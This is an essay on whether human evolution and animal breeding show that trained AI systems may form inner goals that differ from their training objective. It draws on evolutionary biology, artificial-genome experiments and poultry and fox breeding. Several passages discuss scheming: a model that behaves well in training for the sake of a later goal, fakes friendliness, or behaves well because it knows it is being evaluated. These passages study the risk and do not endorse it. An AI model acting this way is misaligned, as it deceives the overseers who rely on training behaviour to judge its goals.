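A genome supplies more than training code but much less than trained weights, so neither mapping fits exactly. A spider can spin a web soon after hatching, while an engineer's code usually starts a network from random weights. A language model's trained weights contain knowledge of French and chemistry, which no child inherits.

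The choice of mapping changes what human evolution implies about inner goals. If the genome corresponds to the weights, the only thing to explain is why selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception.

If the genome corresponds to code, there are two gaps. One is between fitness and the brain's reward circuits. Contraception is an example of this gap, because sex is rewarding whether or not it leads to conception. The nearest equivalent in AI is a fault in the reward function itself, as when models trained with GRPO earned reward for short strings of nonsense.

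Under this mapping, the gap relevant to the inner-goal argument is the other one, between the brain's rewards and the values an adult ends up with. This gap certainly exists, since most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a relative. But adult values are usually recognizably related to past rewards. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a world without them. This gap is also easier to study, because billions of people have grown up under somewhat different conditions, whereas our species evolved only once.

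The weak form of the inner-goal argument still holds under both mappings. Humans provide much weaker evidence for the strong form under the second, because the remaining gap is smaller and more predictable. Alignment can still be hard under the second mapping. Byrnes expects very difficult problems with inner goals under either one, and a developer can also write a bad reward function.

### Concepts that a brain has yet to learn

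Selection might have avoided the first gap by making fitness itself rewarding. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) gives a general reason why it could not easily do so. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They could try to write a program that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees.

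The same obstacle applies to any concept that a brain learns after birth. The genome can specify a circuit attached to cells in the retina, because their location is predictable, and that circuit might release reward at the sight of a cute face. According to Turner, the genome cannot specify a circuit that responds to the thought of death or of cheating on a partner, because those thoughts have no predictable location in the brain.

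Turner supports this by pointing to people blind from birth, whose brains divide up functions very differently from those of sighted people. The concept of a person is probably in a different place in a blind person's brain. If caring about others depended on a circuit that monitored one fixed place, blind people should have lost some of that care. Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 3 percent, after earlier estimates of 4 and 8 percent.

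Replies to Turner's post describe ways around the obstacle. One is imprinting, in which a duckling's genes need only specify a crude detector for something large that moves nearby soon after hatching. The brain then learns what the mother looks like and attaches the urge to follow to that richer concept. This can fail, as when ducklings follow a person. Another reply points out that bodies regulated food, temperature and mating long before large brains evolved. Genes could attach goals to the resulting bodily signals, such as hunger, and leave the brain to learn what relieves them. Turner accepted much of this but did not see how it would make love of family easier to specify.

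*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences account for differences between people, to object that if values are partly heritable, genes must affect them somehow. But genes could do so without locating any concept. A gene that made novelty slightly more rewarding would make some people more adventurous, and adventurousness would then run in families. A commenter on that post estimates that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

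These replies weaken Turner's general claim more than they weaken its application to fitness. Imprinting and hunger both work through something an animal can sense. No ancestor could sense its own genetic fitness or had the concept of it, so a desire for fitness as such did not vary among them, and selection could not increase it. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that evolution seems to differ from machine learning in this way. Early humans had no sensory information about DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of genetics.

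Language models, by contrast, train on text that contains many descriptions of honesty, harm and obedience, and developers can add documents that state exactly what they want. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a model can already represent those aims. Developers also don't need to know in advance where the model represents a concept, because backpropagation reaches every weight that contributed to a rewarded answer. The genome's limits therefore give a specific reason for humans' indifference to fitness that does not apply to an aim a model already understands.

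### Why representing an aim is not having it

A system can represent an aim without acting on it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a system can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. Similarly, a model can predict what a loyal friend would say without being one. A model trained on human text has to represent the aims of heroes, swindlers and bureaucrats, and it cannot pursue all of them at once.

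Whether an aim is a system's own depends on its role in choosing actions. Two networks could contain the same representation of "what the developers want". One scores plans higher when they would bring that about. The other uses the representation only to predict which answers will earn reward, and ranks its plans by something else. Both need an accurate representation to do well in training, and both may give the same answers there. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a schemer that behaves well in training for the sake of a later goal. It would need to understand the intended goal at least as well as an honest system does.

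Evolutionary biologists understand inclusive fitness and still use contraception, which shows that understanding an aim is not enough to make someone adopt it. But they learned the concept long after their reward circuits had evolved, and selection has had almost no time to favour people who care about it. Their case therefore doesn't show what happens when training rewards a learner thousands of times for acting on an aim it already understands.

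If a model can represent the intended aim, there is therefore one fewer obstacle to instilling it. Training must still make that representation guide the model's actions, and do so more strongly than the representation of any other aim that earns the same reward.

### The friendship argument

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a pessimistic conclusion from the same bottleneck. Their argument runs as follows:

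1. Human ancestors did better if others regarded them as good friends.
2. Genes could achieve this cheaply by building people who really were good friends.
3. The alternative was a detailed set of instructions for faking friendship and for betraying people only when it was safe, which a few genes could not hold.
4. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it has much less need of the cheap solution.

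They conclude that an AI could learn to seem friendly without caring about anyone, even in a training environment just like that of early humans. They add that most animals did not evolve to care about others the way humans do. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. They see little hope in raising AI agents in simulated tribes, because evolution might not produce human friendship again even if it restarted from the same point.

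The length of the genome does not by itself favour sincere friendship. A brain that learns could inherit simple rewards for food, safety and status, then work out during its lifetime when to fake affection. The genes for those rewards might be no longer than the genes for real affection. The argument also needs another point that Yudkowsky and Soares make, that people had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. An inborn liking for honesty would have worked at that stage, while calculating when to lie would have led to clumsy lies.

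This point about timing may matter more for AI than the size of the genome does. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about many forms of deception before anyone rewards it for seeming helpful, so it may never go through a stage in which it can only be sincere. However, developers can reward honesty from the start of reinforcement learning, in situations designed so that lies fail.

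The optimists' argument and the friendship argument are compatible. A narrow genome rules out complicated inborn goals of every kind, including a desire for genetic fitness and a finely tuned policy of betrayal. Without that bottleneck, training can more easily produce either a faithful copy of the developers' aim or an elaborate imitation of it. Which one it produces depends on how strongly gradient descent itself favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it favours them to some degree, but less than natural selection does.

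### Networks compressed through an artificial genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested what a bottleneck does to a network. They used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits, which stood for the chemical markers on a real neuron. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Training repeated four steps:

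1. Train the large network on its task for a while.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximation of them.
4. Return to the first step.

The researchers then tested the large network with weights straight from the artificial genome, before any further learning. Its performance at that point is equivalent to inborn ability.

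| Task | Compression | Inborn performance | Performance after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | About 98% correct |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | About 98% correct |
| Recognizing objects in colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |

Networks with random weights scored 10 percent on both tasks. On the video game BeamRider, networks kept nearly all of their performance at about 3,500-fold compression. A short code can therefore specify considerable skill, which counts against the view that a genome can supply only a blank learner and a reward function.

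Compression sometimes helped with new tasks too. The researchers used the first layer of a network trained on colour photographs to start a network that learned to read house numbers. When that layer came from the artificial genome, the new network reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the layer came directly from the trained network. But a genome trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes.

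The result closest to the friendship argument came from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running forward. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which could earn as much reward as running. Networks that started from a genome with 4.9-fold compression learned only to run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn their odd movements.

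This is limited support for the claim that a bottleneck favours straightforward solutions over strange ones that score equally well. A 4.9-fold compression is far smaller than the 170,000-fold gap between genome and cortex, and the learning curves come from only four runs. Both networks were trained by gradient descent, and what the large network learned fed back into the genome, which doesn't happen in animals. The experiment also concerns ways of moving, and a simple way of moving need not come from a benign goal. The most practical implication is that engineers can choose whether to build a bottleneck into an AI's training.

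### Evolved goals and the best internal reward

In other experiments, agents also inherited their goals. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world in which agents searched for food and avoided predators. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the design. Each agent had two small neural networks. An evaluation network rated how good the agent's current situation was, using weights that were set by the genome and stayed fixed for life. An action network chose where to move. The genome set its starting weights too, but it learned from experience to favor moves that led to situations the evaluation network rated higher than the last. Agents reproduced if they had enough energy, without any explicit fitness function.

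Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest, those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman published few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, with a limit of 2,000 steps per trial.

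| Type of agent | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The order of the original three held, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps leave little time for selection. The learner's design mattered more than adding evolution did, since agents that evolved and learned survived 202 steps longer when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. That fits Byrnes's mapping, in which much depends on the engineer's choice of learning algorithm.

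The original experiment also showed that an inherited goal can fade. In early generations, the genes that made food attractive to the evaluation network varied little across the population, because agents needed that goal to learn to approach food. Later agents inherited the habit of approaching food, and the genes for the goal began to vary. Ackley and Littman proposed that the goal no longer mattered once the behaviour was inborn. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect. If the explanation is right, good behaviour is weak evidence that the goal that first produced it remains.

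In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked which internal reward leads to the highest fitness. They tried many reward functions on the same learning agent and recorded the fitness each one produced over a lifetime, without simulating evolution.

In one test, the agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. The food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, but it also made opening a box less unpleasant than other hungry states. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes and learned the route between them, so they were ready when the food arrived.

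The second test gave a much larger difference. A simulated bird looked for worms on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could not see it from a distance. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 simulated worlds.

| Internal reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only, the same as fitness | 1.1 |
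| None, so that the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating plus novelty, in the best proportions | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about fitness did worst. It planned as though its current view told it everything relevant, so it expected worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. The best reward was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it last took ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for eating a worm.

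These results show how proxies can be useful. The best internal reward can never do worse than a reward equal to fitness, because the fitness reward is one of the candidates in the search. It does better when the agent has limits, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best by maximizing only its descendants, but that an agent without this understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

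A capable AI model that already understands its task has less need of intermediate rewards, so its developers can reward the intended result more directly. But a proxy that compensates for a limit can outlast the limit. If the simulated bird became able to see worms from anywhere, its love of novelty would start to reduce the amount of food it gets, and nothing in its own reward would correct this. The human taste for sugar is a similar case. A developer could retrain the bird, but only if someone noticed the change.

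### Learning in context and agent memory

Byrnes's mapping treats training as the AI's lifetime, but language models also learn after training, without any change to their weights. In what researchers call in-context learning, a user can put a few examples of an invented code in the prompt, and the model will often apply the code to new words. Many AI agents also write notes to themselves and read them in later sessions. In both cases, gradient descent has produced a system that then learns by another method, much as selection produced brains. This makes the older mapping of genome to weights somewhat more plausible again.

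Byrnes anticipated the point in an update about the language model GPT-3. Its earlier layers in a sense learn from the text in front of them and its later layers apply the result, an ability produced by an automated search. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. Models have since come to use it more by writing out long chains of reasoning, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain allows much longer calculations. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a token. A model that reads back its own reasoning can continue from where it stopped.

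Training can also select for the ability to learn. Midler and Vazquez (2026) distinguish optimizing a brain's starting state from optimizing its finished performance. They treated a network's weights as a genotype that later generations inherit, combined this with gradient descent, and found that the evolved networks learned significantly faster. Developers may produce a similar effect when they reward an agent only at the end of a long task that requires it to learn along the way. The reward favours weights that are a good starting point for learning. It affects what the agent learns in a given task, including any aims it writes in its notes, only indirectly, as selection does with what an animal learns.

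The proportions are very different, however. A prompt of a million tokens holds at most about 2 megabytes, at up to 17 bits per token. The weights of a model with 4 billion parameters hold 8 gigabytes, about 4,000 times as much. In humans the inherited part is smaller, since the cortex needs about 170,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. A language model therefore brings far more from training, including its representations of human aims, to each new task than a baby brings from its genome. Capacity is only a rough measure of influence, though, because a single sentence in a prompt can redirect everything a model does.

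Developers also have access to this second level of learning, which natural selection never had. They can read an agent's notes, delete them, or train the model on them, as long as the notes express what guides the agent. An agent would need to accumulate about 4 billion tokens of notes to match the capacity of those weights, but it could reach that capacity sooner if developers let it update its own weights as it worked. Byrnes considers this kind of continual learning a likely route to general intelligence. With continual learning, gradient descent would keep changing the network during use, and the agent could acquire new goals in situations its developers had never tested.

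## Objectives set by a person: evidence from selective breeding

The developers of an AI system choose its training objective and data, and can change both. Nobody chose these for the ancestors of humans. Animal breeding lies between the two cases, because a breeder chooses the selection criterion but can change the animals only through their genomes. Breeding experiments therefore help show how much difference a chosen objective makes. To compare them with natural selection, we first need to know whether natural selection has an objective.

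### Whether natural selection has an objective

The inner-goal argument usually starts from the claim that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. Some critics reply that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits keep changing. For example, most peppered moths in England were once light, which hid them from birds. When factory soot blackened the cities, selection favoured dark moths, and they became the common kind. Light moths took over again when the air became cleaner.

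The critics compare this to a keeper who likes light moths. Suppose the keeper has 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and a single gene largely determines their colour. The keeper breeds from all of the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light version of the gene rises from 60 to 67.5 percent, and each copy of it leaves 1.38 times as many copies as the dark version does. This is a ratio of fitnesses, but the keeper was breeding for light colour rather than fitness, just as the farmer breeds cows for milk. The ratio only measures how strongly the keeper favoured light colour. All of these numbers would be the same if birds had removed the same moths.

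Selection can reduce the average fitness of a population. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, and let p be the share of plants with trunks. In this example, with invented numbers, a bush leaves 2 − p offspring and a tree leaves 2.4 − p, so trees always leave more offspring than bushes and eventually replace them. The average then falls from 2 offspring per plant to 1.4, because the trees shade one another.

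Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to rule this out. It equates the rate of increase in average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variance that the average effects of genes account for. Variance can't be negative, so average fitness should never fall. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains that on the modern reading the theorem covers only part of the change. It gives the change that would occur if gene frequencies shifted while every gene kept its old average effect. For one generation,

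partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance ÷ average fitness

When half of the plants are trees, the variance is 0.04 and the average is 1.7 offspring, so the partial change is +0.024. But the share of trees also rises by 0.059, and the extra shade means every plant has 0.059 fewer offspring, so average fitness falls by 0.035 overall.

Birch rejects attributing the positive part to natural selection and the negative part to a change in the environment, because selection caused the extra shade by making trees more common. Restricting the theorem to selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the frequencies of other genes, would exclude the cases in dispute, because selection changes those frequencies.

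Birch also separates four claims that people make when they say that selection maximizes fitness.

| What selection maximizes | Claim about stable populations | Claim about changing populations |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | The average is as high as possible | Selection pushes the average upwards |
| Individual fitness | Every individual has the best available traits | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

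None of the four claims holds in general. In some models with two interacting genes, average fitness falls even without competition between neighbours, because mating breaks up good combinations. Sickle-cell disease is a counterexample to the claims about individuals. One copy of the sickle-cell version of the gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease, so selection preserves both versions of the gene and some children always inherit a harmful combination. The claim about individuals in stable populations is the easiest to defend, since a tree that grows tall is doing the best it can given what its neighbours do. But even this claim holds only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genes are flexible enough to produce the best trait. Birch concludes that biologists should look for principles that hold under stated conditions and then show that those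 conditions applied to a particular trait.

### Why a moving target does not settle the question

Defenders of the inner-goal argument accept most of this biology but deny that it damages the argument. They point out that reinforcement learning has moving targets too, as when a program learns the board game Go through self-play. The critics answer that what counts as a win at Go never changes, whereas natural selection can reverse which traits it favours. For example, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals and spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes the toxin and then the antidote, after which it favours the toxin again.

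This exchange depends on the level of description. The standard is constant for both the bacteria (leaving descendants) and the Go program (winning), but the behaviour that meets it depends on the competition. The order of causes differs between the keeper's moths and wild moths. The keeper's preference for light moths makes them fitter, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive. Wild moths can therefore reasonably be described as selected for survival and reproduction, even though the same equations apply in both cases.

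The defenders also reply that the argument needs only drives that persist while their consequences change, not a fixed target. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death do not prescribe particular actions, so they can lead to very different actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox without evolving a new drive to do so. An AI whose goals stayed the same could likewise begin to act in unfamiliar ways once it had new options.

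This reply works for the weak form of the inner-goal argument. The strong form also requires a large mismatch, and the size of the mismatch in humans depends on how people describe what natural selection favoured. Selective breeding avoids this problem because the breeder chooses the criterion before selection begins.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of their choices with the breeder's equation:

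R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the chosen parents' average for a trait minus the whole population's average. The response, R, is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on.

Suppose the pigs in a herd average 100 kilograms at a certain age, and a breeder chooses parents that average 110. S is then 10. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the offspring average 103 kilograms. The other 7 kilograms of the parents' advantage came from causes that their offspring don't inherit, such as better feeding.

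Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, use another form of the rule:

R = intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation

Intensity is S measured in standard deviations of the trait. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the animal's breeding value, which is the total effect of the genes it can pass on. If the pigs' weights have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, the intensity is 1, the accuracy is √0.3 = 0.55, and the genetic standard deviation is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 kilograms. Multiplying the three again gives 3 kilograms. This form separates how hard a breeder selects from how good the measure is, and it shows that if the accuracy is negative, harder selection makes the trait worse.

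Selection on one trait also changes any trait that shares genes with it. If a breeder selects for X, the correlated response in another trait, Y, is

change in Y = intensity × h(X) × h(Y) × genetic correlation × standard deviation of Y

where h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities. This is the breeder's version of the covariance that lets a proxy rise with an intended trait. Suppose that the pigs also have a score for leg strength, with a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.3, and that its genetic correlation with weight is −0.5. The change in leg strength is 1 × 0.55 × 0.55 × (−0.5) × 10 = −1.5. Each generation is 3 kilograms heavier and has legs 1.5 points weaker, although the breeder never selected for weak legs.

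### Hens chosen singly and by the cage

A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. This can backfire because, according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies lessons from poultry breeding to evaluating scientists, the most productive hens may also be the most vicious, and they peck and even cannibalize the others. Breeders had long known how to combine an animal's own record with its family's average. But according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the older methods assumed that animals do not affect one another's performance.

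Ellen and colleagues drop that assumption by giving each animal two kinds of genetic effect, a direct effect on its own performance and a social effect on each of its companions. In a group of n animals,

total breeding value = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine has genes that increase her own output by 10 eggs a year and reduce each cage mate's by 2. Her total breeding value is 10 − 8 × 2 = −6. She looks like the best hen in the cage, but breeding from her reduces the number of eggs.

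Whether selection backfires in a whole population depends on how the two effects vary together. If cage mates are unrelated and the breeder picks individuals by their own performance, the response has the same sign as

variance of direct effects + (n − 1) × covariance of direct and social effects

In a cage of nine, the response to selection is negative if the covariance between direct and social effects is negative and its magnitude exceeds one-eighth of the direct variance. Even a small harm to each cage mate can be enough, because there are eight of them. If the standard deviation of social effects is a quarter that of direct effects, a correlation of −0.5 between them cancels all progress, and a stronger negative correlation reverses it.

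*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that tested a different criterion on White Leghorn hens. Each shared cage held hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's results. A hen that killed her cage mates therefore lowered her own family's score.

| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
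|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Longer survival accounts for more than half of the increase in eggs. At the original laying rate, hens that lived for 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation.

Unselected hens housed alone had a mortality of 9.1 percent in the sixth generation, so the selected hens survived as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. But because these control hens lived alone, we cannot tell from them whether better care also reduced deaths in the shared cages. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, later compared the selected hens with the control stock and a commercial strain, housing each both alone and in cages of twelve. Ellen and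 colleagues report that in shared cages the selected hens had significantly better plumage than either of the others, which supports a genetic explanation.

Muir compared group selection with no selection, so evidence against individual selection has to come from elsewhere, such as commercial Dekalb XL hens. According to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, more than 20 years of selection significantly raised these hens' egg production, while deaths linked to aggression rose about tenfold among birds with untrimmed beaks. However, other things may also have changed over that period.

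An experiment with Japanese quail made a cleaner comparison, because its two lines had the same aim and differed only in the measure used to choose parents. Muir bred both lines for higher weight at six weeks, keeping the birds in groups of 16 with limited access to food. One line's parents had the best predicted direct effects, and the other's had the best predicted total effects, including effects on companions. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that over 23 rounds of selection, the line chosen for total effects gained about 0.52 grams per round. The line chosen for direct effects gained no weight, and its deaths rose by about 0.32 per round.

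Choosing which animals live together can also correct a flawed measure. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, compared quail that lived with relatives and quail that lived with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family groups and by 0.13 grams in the mixed groups. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family groups and 8.5 percent in the mixed groups. Relatives share genes, so a bird with genes for aggression tends to live with other aggressive birds and to weigh less as a result. Its own weight therefore reflects some of the harm that its genes do.

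In Ellen and colleagues' data, crossbred hens with genes for long survival tended to shorten the lives of their companions, with correlations between −0.37 and −0.83. In mink, the animals that bit others most were also bitten most, with a correlation of 0.90. Selecting individual mink with few bite marks should therefore also reduce biting, whereas selecting individual hens for survival could increase pecking. A breeder could not have predicted this difference from the selection criterion alone.

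### Foxes chosen for tameness

The best-known experiment on breeding for behaviour began in 1959, when the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to domesticate silver foxes. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the researchers started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred only from foxes that responded to people in a friendly way, such as by wagging their tails. About 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation became parents. Occasional matings with foxes from other farms limited inbreeding.

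Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut writes in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the tamest class of foxes, the "elites", made up 2 percent of the sixth generation and about 70 percent of the foxes at the time she was writing. She says the elites charmed everyone they met, so their friendliness extended beyond the people who tested them.

According to *Human Social Evolution*, the foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and legs, new coat patterns, a longer mating season and a less active stress-hormone system. Similar traits occur in many domestic animals, and biologists call the set "domestication syndrome". In *Early Canid Domestication*, Trut (1999) took the foxes' transformation to suggest an interplay between the genetics of behaviour and development. On this view, selection for tameness alone produced the other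 changes.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020) challenged this account by tracing the foxes' ancestors to eastern Canada. Gizmodo reported that fox farmers on Prince Edward Island had been selecting for looks and behaviour since the late nineteenth century. According to *Being a Dog*, the earlier selection for docility lasted more than 50 generations. A later genetic study, described by the Institute for Genomic Biology in Illinois, found that the experimental foxes do not differ meaningfully in origin from other farmed foxes. Some of the unusual traits may therefore have come from the fur trade rather than Belyaev's selection.

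Researchers still dispute the cause of the syndrome. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes it to changes in how domestic animals reproduce. *The domestication of the larynx* defends the link with tameness, partly because researchers who selected wild-caught rats only for tameness also saw unselected changes in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. Unlike the foxes, the rats had no history on fur farms, so they are better evidence that selection has side effects, though they do not establish that tameness causes floppy ears.

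Selection on a simple test of behaviour made friendliness common, and the dispute doesn't change that result. But the foxes' history affects how far one can generalize from the speed of the change. A few of the original foxes were already less aggressive and more curious than the rest, so Belyaev started with useful variation. A developer who rewards a behaviour that a pretrained model already shows has a similar advantage.

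### Unwanted traits that accompany a useful one

Selective breeding has had more serious side effects in farm animals than floppy ears. Broiler chickens, bred for rapid growth, are prone to lameness and heart failure. Dairy cows became less fertile as breeders raised their milk yields. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* explains that selecting pigs for fast, lean growth favoured animals that were more fearful and more prone to a dangerous stress disorder. The muscle changes that made the pigs lean also affected the muscle after slaughter, leaving some of the pork pale and soft.

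Accompanying traits can be beneficial as well as harmful. The same review cites a study in which selection for the body weight of young poultry reduced aggression, while selection for egg production made hens more aggressive. The correlated-response formula allows for both outcomes because a genetic correlation can be positive or negative. Breeders have to measure the correlation in the animals concerned.

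A breeder who notices an unwanted trait can add it to the selection criterion, but the original target then improves more slowly. In the pig example, suppose that good feeding improves both weight and leg strength, and that this masks the genetic conflict so that the two measurements are uncorrelated across the herd. Ranking the pigs by weight plus half of their leg score then keeps leg strength constant. With the same intensity of selection, weight rises by 2 kilograms per generation instead of 3.

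### Whether AI training resembles dog breeding

In 2026 a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposed dog breeding as a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. Developers choose the text, rewards and practice environments, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate and how those dogs live. Nobody bred dogs to maximize their genetic fitness in every environment, so it makes more sense to judge them by how well they behave around people. They turned out well by that standard, since they have lower resting levels of a stress hormone than wolves, and dogs of many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

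The proposal is right that chosen environments matter. In the quail experiment, changing only the birds' companions made the response ten times as large. It is also right that developers have a power parents lack, since a developer can stop rewarding a behaviour in a model, while a child's brain may reward cruelty or cheating whatever its parents want. The proposal also expects gradient descent to work better than breeding, because it assigns credit more finely and involves no genome.

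The proposal overstates developers' control over what they select for by calling it complete. Developers have complete control over the score, just as a farmer has complete control over which hens to breed, but they select for anything that raises the score. If the farmer chooses hens by how many eggs each one lays, that includes attacks on other hens.

Dogs also provide no test of the fourth premise of the inner-goal argument, which concerns what happens when a system gains powerful new options. They live under human control, in conditions similar to those in which people selected their ancestors. The proposal concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners they liked better. Such dogs would still have the affection that breeders favoured, but humans would not be happy with the result.

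Another weakness of the comparison with breeding is that animals don't know they are being selected. A fox doesn't wag its tail at a tester in order to be chosen for breeding and then behave differently. An AI model can represent its own training and might behave well for that kind of reason, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of its goals than the same behaviour would be in a fox. Dog breeding shows that a chosen criterion can shape an animal's dispositions, but it gives little reason to expect the same criterion to work on a learner that understands it.

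### What a choice of objective can fix

The hens and the lean pigs illustrate different failures. Egg counts for individual hens were a bad measure of what farmers wanted, because a hen could raise her own count in ways that lowered the flock's. Pig breeders did want lean growth and got it, but they also got fearfulness, because it shared causes with the growth.

A designer who is free to choose the objective can replace a bad measure, as Muir did by scoring whole cages instead of individual hens. Egg producers had been trimming beaks to limit the damage from pecking, and Muir's results suggest that better selection could make trimming unnecessary. Natural selection has no designer who can notice that it is favouring the wrong thing and switch to another criterion. An AI developer, like a breeder, can replace a faulty reward if someone finds the fault.

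Even with a good objective, a designer who wants to remove an unwanted trait that accompanies it has to discover the trait, measure it and usually accept slower progress. Measuring the trait can be hard. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which breeders counted bouts of feather pecking and reduced them significantly within three generations. But watching hens takes too long for commercial use, and it misses the genes that make some hens more likely to become victims.

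Researchers tried a cheaper way to breed hens for survival, using the survival records of caged relatives. In the three generations when they bred both a high-survival and a low-survival line, hens from the high-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens from the low-survival line. Compared with an unselected line, however, the high-survival hens lived 13 days longer in one generation, 12 days less in another and 19 days longer in the third. Cannibalism among hens depends heavily on crowding, light and climate, so the same genes can give different results in different henhouses.

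The inner-goal argument is mainly about an accompanying trait, a goal that develops alongside the behaviour that training rewards. A developer can select against such a goal if it changes something measurable, as a breeder can select against weak legs by watching animals walk. If the goal never affects behaviour in training, as in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example with doors and red objects, the developer can't select against it by choosing a different score.

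## Human fertility as evidence about inner goals

The inner-goal argument's main example is the claim that natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people today don't aim to do so. Anthropologists have tested part of this claim by counting children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and confirmed that people in rich countries have fewer children than would maximize their fitness. It is harder to say how far human goals depart from fitness, and whether anything similar could happen to a trained AI.

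### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that selection built each adaptation because it helped ancestors reproduce in the conditions they repeatedly met. An adaptation that still raises fitness does so because the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant way. In their view, researchers who apply evolution to behaviour have often got the causes wrong by asking how a present habit raises fitness in present conditions. They call it a "seductive error" to merge the evolutionary process with the mechanisms in an organism's mind and so treat the supposed goal of evolution as the organism's own.

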